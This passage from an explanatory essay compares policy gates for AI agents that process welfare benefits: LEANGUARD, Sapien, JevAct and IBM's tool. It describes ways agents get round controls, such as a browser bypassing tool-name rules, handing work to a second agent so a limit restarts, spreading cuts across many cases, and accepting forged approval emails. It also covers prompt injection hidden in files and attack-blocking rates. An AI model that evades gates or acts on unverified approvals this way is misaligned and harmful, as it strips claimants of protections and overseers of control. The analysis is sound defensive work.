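Here x is the proposed reduction and total(c) is the sum of all reductions to the award over the past year. The $60 reduction goes through, but the $70 one would bring the total to $130, so it needs a signature first.

A large decision can also be spread over many people. The agent might conclude that a certain employer underreports overtime and take $20 a month from each of 3,000 workers. Each reduction is far below the limit, but together they amount to a new $60,000-a-month policy that no official chose. The agency therefore needs a second total that covers all cases the agent changes for the same reason.

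LEANGUARD's conditions can depend on earlier calls within a set period. If a call's outcome is unknown, perhaps because the connection dropped, the gate still counts it towards any limit, so a technical fault can't create extra room under that limit. The agency has to choose the period. If it is short, earlier reductions stop counting too soon, while a long one sends more routine corrections to an official.

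The agency also has to decide what happens after a refusal. Sankar and colleagues built a search for a similar call that the policy would allow. In their example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, so the search changes a request to spend 70 into a request to spend 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. On recorded refusals, the search found an allowed version for 88 of the 252 calls that an edit might have fixed. This kind of edit could be useful for a purchase but would be wrong for Rosa. If her award should fall by $70, reducing it by $40 would fit the limit but leave her award incorrect. The gate should send the proposed $70 reduction to an official unchanged.

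### Tools that no rule names

The agent also has a web browser for looking up employers. Caseworkers edit cases in a browser, so the agent could use its browser to change Rosa's record. A gate that lists the case tools by name would not detect the change.

One answer is to refuse any tool whose effects the gate can't determine. LEANGUARD does this with general shell commands, which let an agent run almost anything on a computer. Such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped when researchers attacked the agents. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at Google, similarly removed a tool that runs any Python code from all the agents in one of their tests, which meant losing a handful of tasks that would have used it.

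Putting the condition in the case system itself is safer still, because a change then goes through the same check whether it comes from a named tool, a browser or a clerk's keyboard. The agent should have its own account without staff permissions. Reddy and colleagues also tested a shop whose tools already refused many forbidden changes. Extra gates brought no benefit there, and task completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop may be due to chance, and part of it came from a bug in one gate.

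The drawback is that the agency has to modify the case system, which may be old, expensive to change and owned by a vendor. Until then, the agency can replace the agent's browser with a tool that only looks up employers. Caseworkers will then have to take some unusual cases that the agent could have handled with a browser.

### Work passed to another agent

If the agent passes some of its cases to a vendor's agent, and the limit on reductions counts only those made in one conversation, the count restarts at zero for the second agent. LEANGUARD lets a policy's author choose whether a condition applies to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource. For benefits, the right choice is to group events by case, so that total(c) includes every reduction to Rosa's award, whichever agent or clerk made it.

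The second agent should get no permission that the first lacks. It can't treat the first agent's message that "the income has been verified" as verification, so the gate has to check the case record for the official's entry. If a rule requires two approvals, approvals from two agents run by the same office shouldn't count as separate, because the agents' mistakes are likely to be related.

All of this requires every agent to use one log. Sharing this log may expose claimants' data to the vendor, and if it goes offline, every agent has to stop reducing benefits. This advice is based more on reasoning than on measurement, because the tests by Lim, Reddy, Sankar and their colleagues all used single agents.

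### An approval the agent has only heard about

While reading Rosa's file, the agent finds an email from a caseworker saying that a supervisor has approved the $600 recovery. The email could be mistaken or forged, or the approval could be for a different month. The agent may accept it anyway in order to finish its task.

LEANGUARD requires a confirmation record created outside the model and never accepts text returned by a tool as evidence of approval. Each confirmation can be used only once and is tied to the exact action, the record it affects, the current version of the data and the details the approver saw. Payment mandates apply the same principle to purchases. In the customer-service tests, 338 of the 1,702 tool calls that LEANGUARD stopped were changes the customer hadn't confirmed.

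Checking the underlying record also keeps false claims about facts from succeeding. In one of the airline tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate looked up the booking instead of relying on what the customer said. With the gates, the agents handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts. Without the gates, they succeeded at most once in 16.

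The weak point is the step that creates the record. Sankar and colleagues used a separate language model to simulate the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. Their proof doesn't cover that step. An agency should use a real screen that shows the official the month, amount and reason, with a button the agent can't press.

When an approval is tied to the version of the data, any edit to the file cancels it. If a clerk corrects Rosa's telephone number, for example, the supervisor has to approve the recovery again, and repeated requests of this kind lead to approval fatigue. The agency can reduce the problem by tying the approval only to the facts that affect the decision.

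### The claimant is not in the conversation

In the airline, shop and bank tests, the person affected is usually the one talking to the agent, so the gate can block a change until she agrees. But Rosa isn't there when a caseworker asks the agent to deal with her file. A rule that "the user must confirm" would let the person who wants the cut consent to it on Rosa's behalf.

The measured violation rates may not carry over to a benefits office either. In the banking tests, another language model played the customer. Lim and colleagues found that an agent running on Qwen3.5-Flash broke the identity rule in 32.0% of tasks with one customer model and 10.4% with a stronger one. The rate might also change with no customer at all, but nobody has measured in which direction.

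The gate therefore needs conditions that only someone other than the caseworker or the agent can satisfy. The postal service can record that the notice arrived, and an official who didn't ask for the cut can rule on Rosa's objection.

The cost is again the extra payments to ineligible people while the agency waits. A correction that raises Rosa's payment needs no objection period, so the agent can make it immediately, subject to any agency checks against overpayment.

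### A policy written for each request

The conditions described so far protect against a few known harms. But caseworkers will make requests nobody planned for, and an agent that follows every fixed rule may still do something its user never wanted. Sapien deals with this by having a language model write a new policy for each request.

The model that writes the policy sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes before the agent reads any files, so an instruction hidden in a payslip can't influence it. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to read the payslips for everyone on today's match list and draft notices. In Sapien's notation the policy might be:

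```
read_match_list@matches
  . (read_payslips(case=PREDICATE(on_list))@slips)*
  . draft_notice(case=PREDICATE(payslips_read))*
```

The dot means "then", the star means "any number of times", and @ saves a result under a name for later checks. The words after PREDICATE name short pieces of code that the model also writes. on_list checks that a case is on today's list, and payslips_read checks that the agent has read that person's payslips. The agent may draft notices only for those people. It can't end an award or edit an income field, because the policy doesn't include those calls.

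Some requests can't be fully translated into a policy at the start. If the caseworker writes "do what's in my supervisor's email", the policy lets the agent fetch that email and leaves a gap for the model to fill once the email arrives. This is more restrictive than allowing everything, but it lets anyone who can alter the email change the policy. Sapien can also send a narrow question to another language model, such as whether a letter accurately summarizes a document.

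Tiffany and colleagues measured protection in a worst case where an attacker controls the agent completely and every language model used as a judge has been fooled, but the original policy faithfully reflects the request. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of permitted calls would achieve its goal. They compared Sapien with a simpler system that only lists which tools a task may use.

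| Test | Models | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks | The same four | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

These models are much newer than gpt-4o-mini. The Toolathlon results are more relevant to a benefits office because the attacks use tools that the task itself needs, as an attack that sent a wrong notice would. In the largest set of those attacks, about a third still succeeded. Most of the successful ones depended on the content of a file or message, or on a request to follow instructions that an attacker could have changed. Sapien might ensure that a notice goes only to Rosa, but it can't reliably ensure that the notice names the right month.

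Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. On a set of 20 long Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with it and 45 without it. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer hadn't seen, such as looking for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

Sapien also increased the average run time on the full set of long tasks from 548 to 679 seconds, mostly because of the time spent writing policies. Two extra minutes hardly matter in a case with a 30-day notice period, but they would matter to a customer waiting on the phone.

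The more serious limitation for Rosa is that Sapien follows the user's request and doesn't question it. If a caseworker asks the agent to end every award on the match list, the policy will permit exactly that. A vague request such as "sort out the flagged cases" may produce a policy that permits almost anything. An agency should therefore require each call to pass both the task's policy and the fixed conditions:

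∀a, c: □(run(a, c) → (task(a) ∧ fixed(a, c)))

Here task(a) means that the policy for the current request allows the call, and fixed(a, c) means that the call meets the conditions that apply to every request. A caseworker's request can then narrow what the agent does, but it can't remove Rosa's right to notice.

### Fixed gates or judgment

Supporters of fixed gates want precise conditions on a small number of serious acts. A gate that checks the booking record produces the same result every time, an auditor can inspect it, and a customer can't argue their way to an exception. But as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, this works only when a record can settle the question. If Rosa writes that she is "confused about the October money", a gate can't determine whether her letter counts as an objection.

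The argument for using judgment is that fixed rules miss acts nobody listed. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which combines rules with judgment. Ordinary code checks facts in the records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The paper examined 101 incorrect calls and found that 42 passed every question derived from the written policy. Those questions covered what the policy allowed, but the 42 calls were wrong because they didn't match the customer's request.

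In a single run of 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model, the code did most of the work.

| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Model's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and model | 72.0% |

Adding the model to the code gained about two tasks, which could easily be chance. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full gate, so the benefit there may have come from the agent being able to reconsider.

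JevAct is also one of the few gates tested on a model from late 2026. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the share of telephone-support tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 74.6% to 82.5%, but this gain disappeared in a check with a different simulated customer. In these tasks, JevAct mainly stopped the agent from giving up too early, so the result offers little evidence about whether such a model would make forbidden changes or how often a gate would catch them.

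JevAct isn't a precondition, because after it objects to a change twice, it lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. This keeps a mistaken judge from blocking a customer forever, but an agency that used JevAct to protect benefits would have to send the case to an official after the second objection instead.

Human judgment also depends on lists. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes IBM software that scans the code an agent has written and pauses for a person's approval if the code uses a listed tool, so somebody must decide in advance which tools are risky. The agents completed more tasks with the software's full set of policies, but Shlomov and colleagues did not measure the effect of the approval step separately.

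The two positions are compatible if fixed conditions decide whether the agent may reduce, stop or redirect a benefit, and a model can only add objections. The model could object, for example, that Rosa's letter looks like a dispute, but it should never be able to allow an action that the fixed conditions block. Sapien treats its judges this way, so an attacker who fools one still faces the rest of the policy. Some objections will be false alarms. In otherwise successful conversations, one of JevAct's checks objected to 26% of the airline agent's decisions to end the conversation or transfer the customer, and the check was switched off for those tasks.

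Officials should see only the cases where their judgment matters. The banking agent made 467 attempts to change records in 96 tasks, or about five per task. If the benefits agent attempted as many changes per file and handled 400 files a day, officials would have nearly 2,000 changes to approve, which would take more than 32 hours at one minute each. If one file in twenty led to a proposed cut and officials reviewed only those, they could give each of the 20 claimants 15 minutes and finish in five hours.
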